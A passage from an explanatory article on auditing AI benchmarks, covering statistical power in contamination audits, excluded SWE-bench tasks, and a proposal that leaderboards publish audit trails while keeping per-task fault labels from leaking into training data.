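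The replica result may also overstate the effect. An audit of this size would detect a true effect of 6 points only about two times in three, and when audits have low power, those that find an effect tend to overestimate it. The auditors could fairly write: "The model scored about 6 points higher on the public questions than their estimated difficulty explains (95% interval 1 to 11). We found no clear advantage from the exact wording, and we can't tell whether the developer trained on the test." They could then repeat the comparison with a stronger reference model whose training data are public and clean.

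The exclusions can change a score even when nobody intends to select favourable items. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for o3 and o4-mini because of technical problems. If a model passed 70% of the 477, its score on all 500 could be from 66.8% to 71.4%.

### Publishing an audit trail

Ganhotra proposes a similar rule for leaderboards, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Every published score would come with an account of how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what they did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would show a second score for that part.

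The rule would also cover companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 says the model scored 73.1% on a private programming test, against 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but doesn't explain what the test contains or how it was checked. Ganhotra also criticises OpenAI for publishing the conclusions of its two SWE-bench audits but not the label for each task. With those labels, other researchers could recalculate old scores or check whether models that pass the broken tasks have memorised them.

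Cost is a weak excuse for leaving out the review. Wang and colleagues estimate that their automated audit of a 500-task benchmark costs $200 to $400, though people would still have to check its findings.

A detailed public record can cause a leak, however. If organisers published a list of the function names that hidden tests require, the next generation of models would learn from it how to pass those tests. For benchmarks still in use, the organisers could publish the number and types of faults and give the labels for each task only to independent auditors. They could release the full list once they have repaired or retired the tasks.
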